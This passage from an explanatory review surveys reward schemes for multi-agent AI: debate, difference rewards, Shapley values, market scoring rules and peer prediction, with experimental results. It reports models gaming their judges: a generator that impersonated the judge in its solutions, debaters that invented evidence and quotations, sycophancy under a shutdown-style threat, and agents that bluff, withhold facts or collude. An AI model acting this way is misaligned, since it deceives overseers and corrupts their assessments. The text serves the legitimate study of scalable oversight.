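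For about half of the 473 plants in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants polluted less. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using more honest auditors.

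The new system made it harder for plants to reward a favorable report and easier for the regulator to catch a false one. Because the researchers introduced all the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed, though other evidence from the second year suggests paying for accuracy helped. A company could copy most of this design for AI agents by choosing checkers at random, keeping their rewards separate from those of the agent whose work they check, and rechecking a sample of their verdicts.

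## Does rewarding debaters for winning bring out more information?

A checker that shares the reward for approved work has a reason to overlook mistakes. In a debate, the second agent has a reason to point them out, because it earns more when a judge rejects what the first agent says.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems this way in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two agents argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which of them is right. If *r* is the share of the judge's votes that go to X, the rewards are

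$$R_X = r \qquad\qquad R_Y = 1 - r$$

The debaters' rewards always add up to 1, so the debate is in effect a zero-sum game. Each reward is also relative in a sense, but it depends on what the judge believes rather than on who is right.

Like a person competing in a tournament, a debater rewarded for winning does better if it withholds facts that help its opponent. Supporters of debate hope the opponent will bring up whatever the debater leaves out.

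A debate can also narrow a large question to one the judge can answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One debater writes the change, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that uses an outside library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is in use, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

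*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) summarizes the 2018 proposal's proof that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a modest amount of memory but may need an enormous amount of time.

### When rivals reveal what they know

Economists have asked the same question about lawyers and lobbyists. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts studied people who want to influence a decision. These people can withhold facts but not invent them, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they report.

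A skeptical judge may need only one such person. Suppose X wants the company to choose supplier A and knows A's delivery score, from 1 to 5. If X stays silent, the judge can assume that the score is 1, because X would have revealed anything better. But this works only if the judge knows that X has the score and favors A.

Opposed interests can make up for the judge's ignorance. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, Milgrom and Roberts showed that the judge can learn all the facts if, whatever the truth is, somebody wants the judge to know it. When two debaters disagree, any fact that hurts one helps the other, so one of them always wants the judge to know it.

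However, rewarding debaters for winning brings out a fact only if the debater it helps knows it. In the hidden profile, seven facts favor supplier A and four favor B. If X and Y both know all eleven, X argues for A with seven facts, Y argues for B with four, and a judge who counts the facts will pick A. With the original split, X knows only three of the facts for A. Y knows two others but withholds them because they would help X win. The judge hears three facts for A and four for B, and picks B.

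Rewarding debaters for winning therefore suits questions where both debaters know more than the judge, but it suits a team much less well when each member knows something the others don't.

Competition can also give agents a reason to look for facts in the first place. Dewatripont and Tirole argued this in *Advocates* (1999), using a model in which an employer can base pay on the final decision but not on how hard anyone investigated.

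Suppose the company will switch to A or B only if it has strong evidence for one and not the other. Investigating either supplier costs 0.1 and turns up strong evidence 40% of the time. A single investigator who earns 1 if the company switches can expect 0.4 from investigating A alone. Investigating both raises this to 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48. The second investigation adds only 0.08, less than it costs, so the investigator skips it.

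Now suppose X earns 1 if the company picks A, and Y earns 1 if it picks B. When both investigate, each can expect to earn 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. Staying idle earns nothing, so both investigate. The single investigator has a weaker incentive because strong evidence on both sides cancels out and leads to the same decision as no evidence. An investigator who found evidence for both suppliers would also gain by hiding the evidence for one of them.

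### When the judge can't check a claim

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about competition. They treat debate as cheap talk, which means that debaters can send any message, true or false, without a direct penalty.

Let θ be the right answer, either 1 or 0. The weight of a message *m* as evidence is

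$$\ell(m) = \log \frac{P(m \mid \theta = 1)}{P(m \mid \theta = 0)}$$

given what the judge already knows. Suppose X argues for supplier A and says that A's contract guarantees delivery, which is true if A is the right choice and false if it isn't. If the judge can't check, X says so in both cases. The ratio is then 1, its logarithm is 0, and the judge learns nothing. If the judge can expose a false claim 80% of the time, a claim that survives the check is five times as likely when A is right. A judge who started at 50% should now be 83% sure of A.

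Chen and colleagues compare three kinds of debate by how often an ideal judge would be wrong. Let $I_0$ be what the judge knows before the debate, $M$ the messages, and $R(\cdot)$ the lowest possible error rate given some information.

In competitive debate, each agent's reward is the probability that the judge takes its side. Since the truth doesn't enter into the reward, both debaters may send the same messages whatever the truth is. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. At worst, then, the debate adds nothing:

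$$V_{\text{competitive}} = R(I_0)$$

An ideal judge can't do worse than this because it can ignore the debaters, but a real judge may believe them.

In consensus-seeking debate, the agents' reward is the probability that they agree. Only the part of the discussion that both accept, $\Phi(M)$, survives. Discarding the rest can't help an ideal judge:

$$R(I_0, \Phi(M)) \ge R(I_0, M)$$

It does harm if the discarded disagreements would sometimes have changed the verdict.

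In collaborative debate, each agent's reward is the amount of information that its message adds about the right answer, and the judge sees everything, including disagreements. Chen and colleagues conclude that

$$V_{\text{collaborative}} \le V_{\text{consensus}} \le V_{\text{competitive}}$$

This ranking depends a lot on the definitions, because Chen and colleagues judge competitive debate by its worst equilibrium and the other two by their best. They acknowledge that competitive debate can also reach an equilibrium with informative messages.

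They also claim that collaborative debate is strictly better whenever its messages carry any information. That isn't quite right, because information reduces errors only if it sometimes changes the judge's decision. Suppose a judge is 90% sure of A, and a message will change that to either 95% or 80%. The message is informative, but the judge picks A either way and is wrong just as often as before.

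The two theories conflict less than they seem to. Milgrom and Roberts assume that the judge can verify every fact, while Chen and colleagues' proof puts no limit on what debaters can say. Much of the disagreement about debate is therefore about how well the judge can check claims. Consulting several people can help even when nobody can check what they say, according to a 2002 result by Battaglini that Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari cite.

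### Competing, agreeing and collaborating

Chen and colleagues tested the three kinds of debate on finding errors in answers written by GPT-4. Different models tend to miss different errors. A judge that always sided with whichever of two models was right would have made 18% to 77% fewer mistakes than the better model alone, depending on the pair and the task.

The table shows average results over ten runs. The F2 score runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes a missed error more heavily than a false alarm. The first model in each pair also served as the judge.

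| Pair of models | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate did far worse than a single model. The debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims, and the judge missed many more errors. Consensus-seeking debaters often repeated each other almost word for word, and a strong model sometimes gave up a correct judgment to agree with a weaker model.

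Collaboration's lead over consensus is much smaller, and using F2 makes it look larger because F2 favors methods that flag many answers. If half of the answers contained an error, a model that flagged every answer would score 83. In another set of results, with six pairs, Chen and colleagues also reported F1, which weights precision and recall equally. Competitive debate still came last of the three in every pair, but collaboration's lead over consensus shrank, and in one pair it disappeared.

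Competitive debate was also at a disadvantage because the two agents had to take opposite sides even when they agreed, while collaborative debate skipped those cases. When Chen and colleagues let competitive debate skip them too, it improved but still did worse than collaborative debate for every pair.

Besides changing the agents' goals, the instructions for collaborative debate told agents to support their claims with quotations, which a program checked word for word. Agents also had to look for weaknesses in their own claims and state how confident they were. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from making claims easier to check. The goals were also set only through prompts, so the results don't show what agents would learn from being rewarded for providing information.

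### Threatening the losers

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, put much more pressure on the debaters. They describe an agent's reward as

$$R_i = \lambda_1\, G_{\text{task}} + \lambda_2\, G_{\text{comp}}$$

where the first term measures how well the agent does the task and the second how well it does against the others. An ordinary debate has $\lambda_2 = 0$. In the competitive version, the prompt told agents that only one of them could win and that the loser would "be removed from the platform". It also told them that the task came first. The main experiments compared debates with and without this prompt but did not try different weights.

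Another model rated the agents' messages for four signs of what the researchers call over-competition:

- puffery, or exaggerating the value of one's own work
- an incendiary tone, meant to provoke fear or anger
- aggressiveness toward other agents
- sycophancy toward the judge or the other agents

The table shows results for groups of four leading models from 2025. Accuracy is the share of responses that contained the right answer. Factuality is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a web search supported an agent's claims.

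| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | With the threat | Threat and fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult search questions | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| | Over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open research questions | Factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| | Over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | Factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| | Over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

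The threat did the most damage on tasks with no single right answer, where agents bragged much more and made less accurate claims. On the search questions, accuracy fell only slightly.

The "fair judge" commented after each round on qualities such as correctness and clarity. Its comments reduced over-competition on all three tasks and made claims in the open-ended tasks more accurate, but they halved accuracy on the search questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that the comments made agents converge and discouraged the speculative guesses needed to answer hard questions.

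A judge that favored particular agents regardless of their work made agents more sycophantic. Letting the agents vote on which proposal was worst reduced over-competition, but their votes became more aggressive over the rounds, and they increasingly criticized rivals to protect themselves.

These measures are weak evidence of withholding, because an agent can brag while revealing everything it knows or politely keep a fact to itself. The prompt also combined a reward for winning with a threat of removal, so a milder contest might have done less harm.

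### Does listening to a debate help the judge?

A debater's win rate can rise without the judge becoming more accurate. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) therefore defines win rate and judge accuracy separately. If two equally skilled debaters each argue both sides, each wins half the time, whether the judge is always right or guessing.

Early experiments used questions about long stories. In the version described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, only the debaters had read the story, but they could show the judge verified quotations. Debate was usually compared with consultancy, in which one agent argues for an answer unopposed. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate had beaten consultancy in several such experiments by 2024. The benefit shrank or disappeared when the judge could see the same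 material as the debaters, so some of the early success came from debaters retrieving facts that the judge lacked.

In more recent experiments, the debaters are more capable than the judge, rather than having a text the judge can't see. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. Among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among people who talked to a single consultant instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

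The gain is less impressive than it looks, because the people who read debates started almost nine points below 50% and could have made up that difference by tossing a coin. They still ended up about nine points ahead of the people who had a consultant.

Results for model judges were mixed. In one set of tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but that drop could be due to chance.

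Elasky and colleagues' results help explain when debate works for model judges. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticized it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The table shows how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1 over consultancy. Macro-F1 is a score that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

| Debaters | Judge | Change in score |
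|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarize the objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the theory that how well debate works depends on whether the judge checks the objections.

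When debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from a single critique. The critic was also free to agree with the solution. The experiment is therefore better evidence for consulting a second, well-informed agent than for making two agents compete.

### Training debaters to win

The original proposal was to train agents by rewarding them for winning, but none of these prompted debates trains agents. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success with such training, on questions where the judge couldn't see the source text.

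Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate training on difficult math problems that the judge could read in full. They trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, both to solve problems as the generator and to argue as the critic that the solutions were wrong. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favored the generator, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

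Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the generator kept its gains.

Peak accuracy was modestly higher with debate (74.7%) than without it (72.6%). A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy with debate also didn't collapse after the peak. This is more useful than the higher peak, because a developer who has no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

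Training also changed what the critic told the judge. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution. Some of its objections identified real gaps in the reasoning, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. Rewarding the critic for winning brought out more criticism, but it also discouraged the critic from telling the judge when it had found nothing wrong, which would have been useful to know.

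The researchers also had to limit critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. In similar training that Kenton and colleagues discuss, the generator became more accurate even as the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable and brought the generator's accuracy close to what it was with the stronger judge. Rebuttals may therefore matter more during training than they did in Elasky and colleagues' tests, where nobody trained the critic to win.

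In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. This critic learned slowly, although another version learned to recognize correct solutions well. A debater that can recognize the correct answer may still be unable to convince a weak judge of it.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An honest debater can lose to an argument too complicated to check, even when the judge is careful. Suppose X presents an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Under the original rules, Y has to choose one step to attack. A random choice finds the false step only 1% of the time, so X usually wins. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

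Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules. X, the "prover", breaks its claim into smaller claims, and Y, the "estimator", estimates the probability that each is true. X then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. Y no longer has to find the flaw, because it can express doubt about every step and X has to show that a particular estimate is wrong.

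They prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power. An honest prover can win too, but only with a stable argument, one in which small changes to the probabilities of the steps have little effect on the conclusion. If a conclusion depends on 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, it has only a 37% chance of being true. The judge would reject such an argument even if every step were true. A July 2026 revision changed the definition of stability to correct an error in the main theorem.

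Guan and Hou tried to train language models under these rules on questions about long passages. They scored the estimator on how close its probabilities came to the truth, and rewarded the prover for exposing bad estimates and reaching correct answers. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear improvement. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behavior barely changed.

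Guan and Hou say this does not refute the theory, but they blame a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach, rather than the size of the models. Their experiments can't establish that explanation, because the models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, the debates were short, and the prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the original one. Since the prover learned almost nothing, the results also don't show how a more capable one would respond to the same reward.

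## Can an agent be paid for the information it adds?

A debater is rewarded for persuading the judge, whether or not the judge reaches the right answer. A designer who can check the answer later can instead reward each agent for how much its information improved the group's result. There are several ways to measure that improvement, and they give agents different incentives to share.

### The result without one agent

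One way is to pay each agent its marginal contribution, as Li, Tian and colleagues did with their "thinker". This is also called a difference reward:

$$D_i = G(\text{everyone}) - G(\text{everyone except } i)$$

Here $G$ is the team's result. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer studied such rewards long before language models, in works such as *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) explains that they called one version the "wonderful life" utility because it loosely compares the world as it is with one in which the agent never existed.

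Suppose the company picks the right supplier 50% of the time with no information, 70% with only X's facts, 60% with only Y's and 90% with both. X's difference reward is 0.9 − 0.6, or 0.3, and Y's is 0.9 − 0.7, or 0.2.

X's actions cannot change how well the team would have done without X, so the subtracted term is constant for X. Any change in X's behavior that raises its reward therefore raises the team's result by the same amount. An agent that reasons about its reward should behave exactly as it would under a team reward.

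The subtraction helps in training because it removes much of the other agents' luck from the reward. In the earlier example, where X sent Y either a useful clause or filler, a shared reward often reinforced the filler. Suppose filler helps Y no more than silence does, and a program reruns Y without X's message but with the same luck. Then filler always earns 0, and the clause earns 1 in the 30% of cases where Y needed it. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* reports that agents usually learn far more easily from a wonderful life reward than from a team reward.

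Language models make this harder because they can answer the same question differently each time. If Y's two runs are independent, filler earns a reward of 1 in 24% of attempts and −1 in another 24% by chance, so a developer would have to average many runs.

The program must also undo everything X influenced. If X tells Y a fact and Y repeats it to the team, deleting only X's messages leaves the fact in the discussion, and X gets no credit for it. Wolpert and Tumer's formal definition avoids this by resetting everything the agent's action affected. For a conversation, that means rerunning it from the point where X first spoke.

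### Sharing out the credit

Difference rewards don't have to add up to what the team gained. In the example above they total 0.5, although the two agents together raised accuracy by only 0.4. They can also total less than the gain. If X and Y both know a fact that raises accuracy from 50% to 80%, the team would do just as well without one of them, so neither gets a reward.

Under the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, the agents' shares always sum to the team's total reward. Each agent's share is the average of what it would add when joining the team, taken over every possible order in which the agents could join one at a time.

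| Agent | Adds if it joins first | Adds if it joins second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Total | | | 0.40 |

When both agents know the same fact, each has a Shapley value of 0.15. That seems fairer than giving them nothing, but it brings back some rivalry. If only X gives the team the fact, X earns 0.3. If Y then presents the same fact as its own discovery, Y takes half of X's reward without improving the decision. So X has a reason to keep the fact from Y until the team has credited X with it.

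The Shapley value also takes much more computation than difference rewards. With *n* agents, difference rewards need *n* + 1 results, one for the full team and one with each agent missing. The Shapley value needs a result for every possible subset of agents, or 2ⁿ. For ten agents that is 11 results against 1,024, and for 30 agents, 31 against more than a billion. Developers can estimate the Shapley value from a random sample of the orders in which agents could join the team, but this adds some noise.

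### Paying for a better estimate

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a reward that needs no reruns. The group keeps a public estimate of the probability that some claim is true, and agents take turns changing it. Once the truth is known, each agent earns the score of its new estimate minus the score of the one it replaced. With a logarithmic score, an agent that moves the probability of what turned out to be true from *r* to *r′* earns

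$$\log_2 \frac{r'}{r}$$

An agent earns 1 bit, in these units, for doubling the probability of the truth.

Suppose the claim that A is the better supplier is true. X moves the estimate from 0.5 to 0.7 and earns log₂(0.7/0.5), or 0.485 bits. Y then moves it from 0.7 to 0.9 and earns 0.363 bits. Together they earn 0.848 bits, the same as a single agent would have earned for moving the estimate from 0.5 to 0.9. If the claim had been false, X would have lost 0.737 bits and Y would have lost 1.585 bits.

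The total payment depends only on the first and last estimates because the intermediate estimates cancel out, so a designer can let any number of agents make any number of changes without paying more. For a yes-or-no question that starts at 50%, the designer can lose at most 1 bit.

Like the Shapley value, this rule pays an agent for what it adds to what others have contributed. But it uses only the order in which the agents actually reported, while the Shapley value averages over all possible orders.

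An agent that reports once does best by being honest. If it believes the claim has probability *p* and the estimate stands at $r_0$, reporting *r* brings an expected reward of

$$p \log_2 \frac{r}{r_0} + (1-p) \log_2 \frac{1-r}{1-r_0}$$

The slope of this expression is zero when *p*/*r* equals (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), which happens only when *r* = *p*. For example, if the estimate is 0.5 and X believes 0.7, X expects to earn 0.119 bits by reporting 0.7, but only 0.088 by reporting 0.6. If X reported 0.9, it would lose 0.103 bits on average.

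This reward is individual but not quite absolute. X loses nothing if Y improves the estimate later, but it does lose if Y reports X's fact first. So the rule encourages X to report its information but discourages X from telling a colleague beforehand.

### When it pays to wait or mislead

Chen, Reeves and colleagues point out in *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets* that an agent with more than one turn may do better by hiding what it knows or by lying. Suppose X believes a true claim has a probability of 0.9. X first lowers the estimate from 0.5 to 0.2. Y takes this as evidence and lowers it to 0.1, and X then raises it to 0.9. X loses 1.322 bits on its first move and earns 3.170 on its last, for a total of 1.848, compared with 0.848 for an honest report. The extra bit is the one Y loses by trusting X's first move.

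Even agents that never lie can gain by waiting. Whether they do depends on how their facts fit together, which Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, analyze in general terms. Two facts are substitutes if each is worth less once you know the other. They are complements if each is worth more. Writing *V* for how well someone can do with some information, *x* and *y* are substitutes in the simplest sense if

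$$V(x, y) - V(x) \le V(y) - V(\text{nothing})$$

and complements if the inequality points the other way. A barometer reading and a glance at the clouds are substitutes for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together.

The table shows what two agents would earn on average under Hanson's rule if each honestly revealed its information in turn.

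| What X and Y know | First to speak earns | Second to speak earns |
|---|---|---|
| The same decisive fact | 1 bit | 0 |
| One clue each, right 70% of the time, with independent errors | 0.119 | 0.100 |
| The result of one check each, where A is right only if it passes both | 0.311 | 0.500 |
| One private bit each, where A is right only if the bits match | 0 | 1 bit |

(Each check and each bit is like a separate coin toss.)

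In the last case, X's bit alone gives the group no information about the supplier, so if X reports first, the estimate stays at 50% and X earns nothing. Y can then compare the two bits, move the estimate to 0% or 100%, and collect the whole reward, so each agent would rather report second. The two checks also give agents a reason to wait, though a weaker one, while agents with clues or copies of the same fact benefit from reporting early.

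*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) proves that this pattern holds much more widely. When the truth produces each clue independently, as when several customers try a product made from either good or bad materials, immediate honesty is the only equilibrium. But if the clues are independent of one another and jointly influence the outcome, as votes do in an election, immediate honesty is not an equilibrium.

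Gao, Zhang and Chen show in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* that when the number of turns is fixed, an agent reveals nothing until every agent whose last turn comes earlier has finished. They compare the facts in this setting to pieces of a jigsaw puzzle. The comparison also fits fairly well when a designer gives each agent a different part of a problem.

Chen and Waggoner extended both results, using stricter versions of their definitions. With substitutes, agents in every equilibrium rush to reveal what they know, and with complements they delay as long as possible. They also found that for some sets of facts, no scoring rule can turn them into substitutes. In the matching-bits example, X's bit alone doesn't change what anyone should believe, so no score based on the estimate can reward it.

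In these models every agent is honest on its last turn, so delayed information still comes out before a fixed deadline. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues show that without a last turn, agents never reveal all their independent facts in a finite number of turns. They propose making the rewards shrink over time, which brings the estimate toward the fully informed one at a rate they can bound. Giving each agent exactly one turn would also remove any reason to wait, but the agent with the first matching bit would still earn nothing for revealing it. The Shapley value would instead give each of the two agents half a bit.

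The proofs assume that agents can work out each other's facts from the estimates. This assumption fails when the question is whether two agents' bits match, because X's honest estimate is 50% whichever bit it has. If the agents could post only numbers, the estimate would stay at 50% forever, even though their two bits together determine the answer. To reach that answer, the agents need to be able to send their bits.

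### What would these rewards do in a hidden profile?

In the hidden profile with three agents, everyone knows one fact favoring supplier A and four favoring B, and each agent also has two private facts favoring A. Suppose a judge starts with the common facts and the agents then reveal their private facts in turn. Each fact doubles the odds of the supplier it favors. The last column shows what Hanson's rule pays if A turns out to be the right choice.

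| After hearing from | Facts for A and B | Judge's choice | Probability of A | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 and 4 | B | 11% | |
| X | 3 and 4 | B | 33% | 1.585 bits |
| Y | 5 and 4 | A | 67% | 1 bit |
| Z | 7 and 4 | A | 89% | 0.415 bits |

If the designer pays only for changes in the decision, Y gets everything and X and Z get nothing. X's and Y's facts are then complements, which creates much the same problem as the matching bits. A difference reward based on the decision would be zero for all three agents, because any two of them can change the judge's decision. Each agent's Shapley value would be one third.

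Rewarding changes in the estimate works better, because X gets credit for its facts before they change the decision. X still thinks B is more likely, but it expects to earn about 0.25 bits by revealing its facts for A. Stasser and Titus's students argued for the candidate they already preferred, whereas this reward gives an agent a reason to share facts that favor the other candidate. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* bases its rewards on a related idea.

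The judge is essential, however. Suppose the agents only post estimates, starting from 50%, and don't know which facts they have in common. X has three facts for A and four for B, so it posts a 33% chance that A is right. Y's own facts also point to 33%. If Y thinks X has seen the same facts, it leaves the estimate at 33%. If it thinks X's facts are all different, it lowers the estimate to 20%. Either way, the team picks B. A designer should therefore reward agents for how their facts change a judge's estimate, rather than let them trade estimates without sharing the facts.

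### Rewarding votes that move the group toward the truth

Some groups combine opinions without discussion. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, Wang, Su, Wang and Plotkin compared rewards in a model of such a group. Each member sees one of many factors that affect an outcome, gives an opinion based on it, and gradually imitates members who earn more. *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines* (Wang, Su and Plotkin, 2026) summarizes and extends this work.

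When members earned more for being accurate themselves, they all ended up looking at the single most predictive factor, as in Mann and Helbing's model. The alternative, which the researchers call feedback, pays a member

$$\pi_i = y_i\,(Y - \hat{Y})$$

where $y_i$ is the member's opinion, $Y$ is the truth and $\hat{Y}$ is the group's prediction. Suppose the truth is +1 and the group predicts −1, so the last factor is 2. A member whose opinion was +0.5 earns 1, and a member whose opinion was −1 loses 2. If the group is right, everyone gets zero. For yes-or-no questions, feedback therefore resembles Mann and Helbing's minority reward in paying members for being right when the group is wrong.

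With feedback, the group became almost perfectly accurate on linear problems, where the answer depends on a weighted sum of the factors, but did no better than chance on problems like the matching bits. The 2026 paper proves that no individual reward can fix this when the group only adds up its members' opinions, because adding up opinions about separate bits can't show whether the bits match.

Wang and colleagues solved such problems by changing both the voting and the reward. They divided about 10,000 simulated members into 101 groups, let each group vote, and then took a majority of the groups' verdicts. A member received feedback only when its opinion was pivotal, so that removing it or counting it twice would have changed the group's verdict. On four test problems with two factors, accuracy reached 92% to 97%, though it fell on problems with more factors. Accuracy stayed at chance when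 they used groups with ordinary feedback, or a single vote that rewarded only pivotal members.

These members can't talk to one another. Two language models with matching bits could solve the problem by exchanging one message each, so the result matters most for large groups whose members vote separately. The result also shows that a reward for useful opinions can fail if the group has no way to combine them properly.

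### Scoring agents without an answer key

All of these rewards require someone to find out the right answer eventually. Peer prediction tries to do without one by scoring each agent's answer against the answers of others. Paying for agreement alone would reward checkers for approving everything, so peer prediction instead asks how much X's answer helps someone predict Y's:

$$S_X = \log_2 P(\text{Y's answer} \mid \text{X's answer}) - \log_2 P(\text{Y's answer})$$

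Suppose answers A and B are equally likely to be right, and agents X and Y each have an independent clue that is right 70% of the time. Y reports its clue honestly, and the predictor assumes X does too. Their clues agree 58% of the time, so when X says "A", the predictor raises the probability that Y says "A" from 50% to 58%. On average, X earns 0.019 bits by reporting its clue, loses 0.056 bits by reporting the opposite, and loses 0.019 bits by always saying "A".

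Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but there are others. If both agents always say "A" and the predictor knows it, X's answer adds nothing to the prediction and everyone scores zero. Neither agent can improve its score by becoming honest alone, so this is also an equilibrium, which economists call uninformative. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, add that in the original versions of peer prediction, honesty is typically not the equilibrium that gives the highest reward.

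The formula above rewards honesty more than always saying "A", but agents can earn even more by basing their verdicts on an irrelevant feature that both can see. Suppose half of the reports that X and Y check are long, and both agents approve the long ones and reject the short ones. Each verdict then predicts the other perfectly, which earns one bit, over 50 times the reward for honesty in the example. Copies of the same language model probably respond to many of the same irrelevant features, and training could lead them to use the same one without exchanging a message.

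People can find such equilibria too. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, in which several people played a repeated game in real time. The players coordinated on answers that gave no useful information.

Results with language models are more encouraging. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Four copies of the model, one of which was told to deceive, then answered questions from 85 subjects. A model with only 135 million parameters acted as the predictor. Training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers restored most of the lost accuracy without an answer key. It worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary judge model 50 times the size of the predictor.

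In a separate test of how well scores could identify deceptive answers, ordinary judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times as large as the model doing the scoring. It only tests whether one answer makes the others easier to predict, so the weaker model doesn't have to recognize a lie.

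Training a non-deceptive Llama model this way barely changed it, so the method seems better at restoring honesty than at improving accuracy. It is also slower. Scoring two models on about 37,000 questions took 20 to 80 GPU hours, compared with 10 to 30 for judging one model in the usual way.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the agents start with the same beliefs about how likely each answer is, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives them a higher reward. With different beliefs, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough agents. But the proofs cover one agent deceiving on its own, and the researchers say collusion needs further work. In their training experiment, three of the four copies had no instruction to deceive, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if most of the agents lied in the same way.

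Peer prediction also works poorly for a hidden profile. The facts that best predict what Y will say are the ones Y already knows, so X can score well by repeating the four common facts for supplier B. X's private facts for A help much less, because Y has never seen them. Without an answer key, the reward may therefore encourage agents to discuss what everyone already knows, as groups of people tend to do.

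## Which rewards have taught language models to share and use information?

Most developers who train language models to work together use questions with known answers, so they can reward an agent for improving the other agents' answers or for each useful fact it passes on.

### Rewarding agents for correcting each other

In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to discuss math problems and questions about whether one statement follows from another. Each agent first answers alone, then reads the others' answers and answers again, for up to three turns, and a majority vote decides the final answer. Another model, called a verifier, scores every answer from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be right. In tests, it judged about nine in ten answers correctly.

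The researchers define three rewards based on these scores. Suppose X's first answer scores only 0.2 but contains an idea that helps Y. In each of the next two turns, X scores 0.3 and Y scores 0.9.

| Reward | What counts toward it | X earns for its first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The score of that answer | 0.20 |
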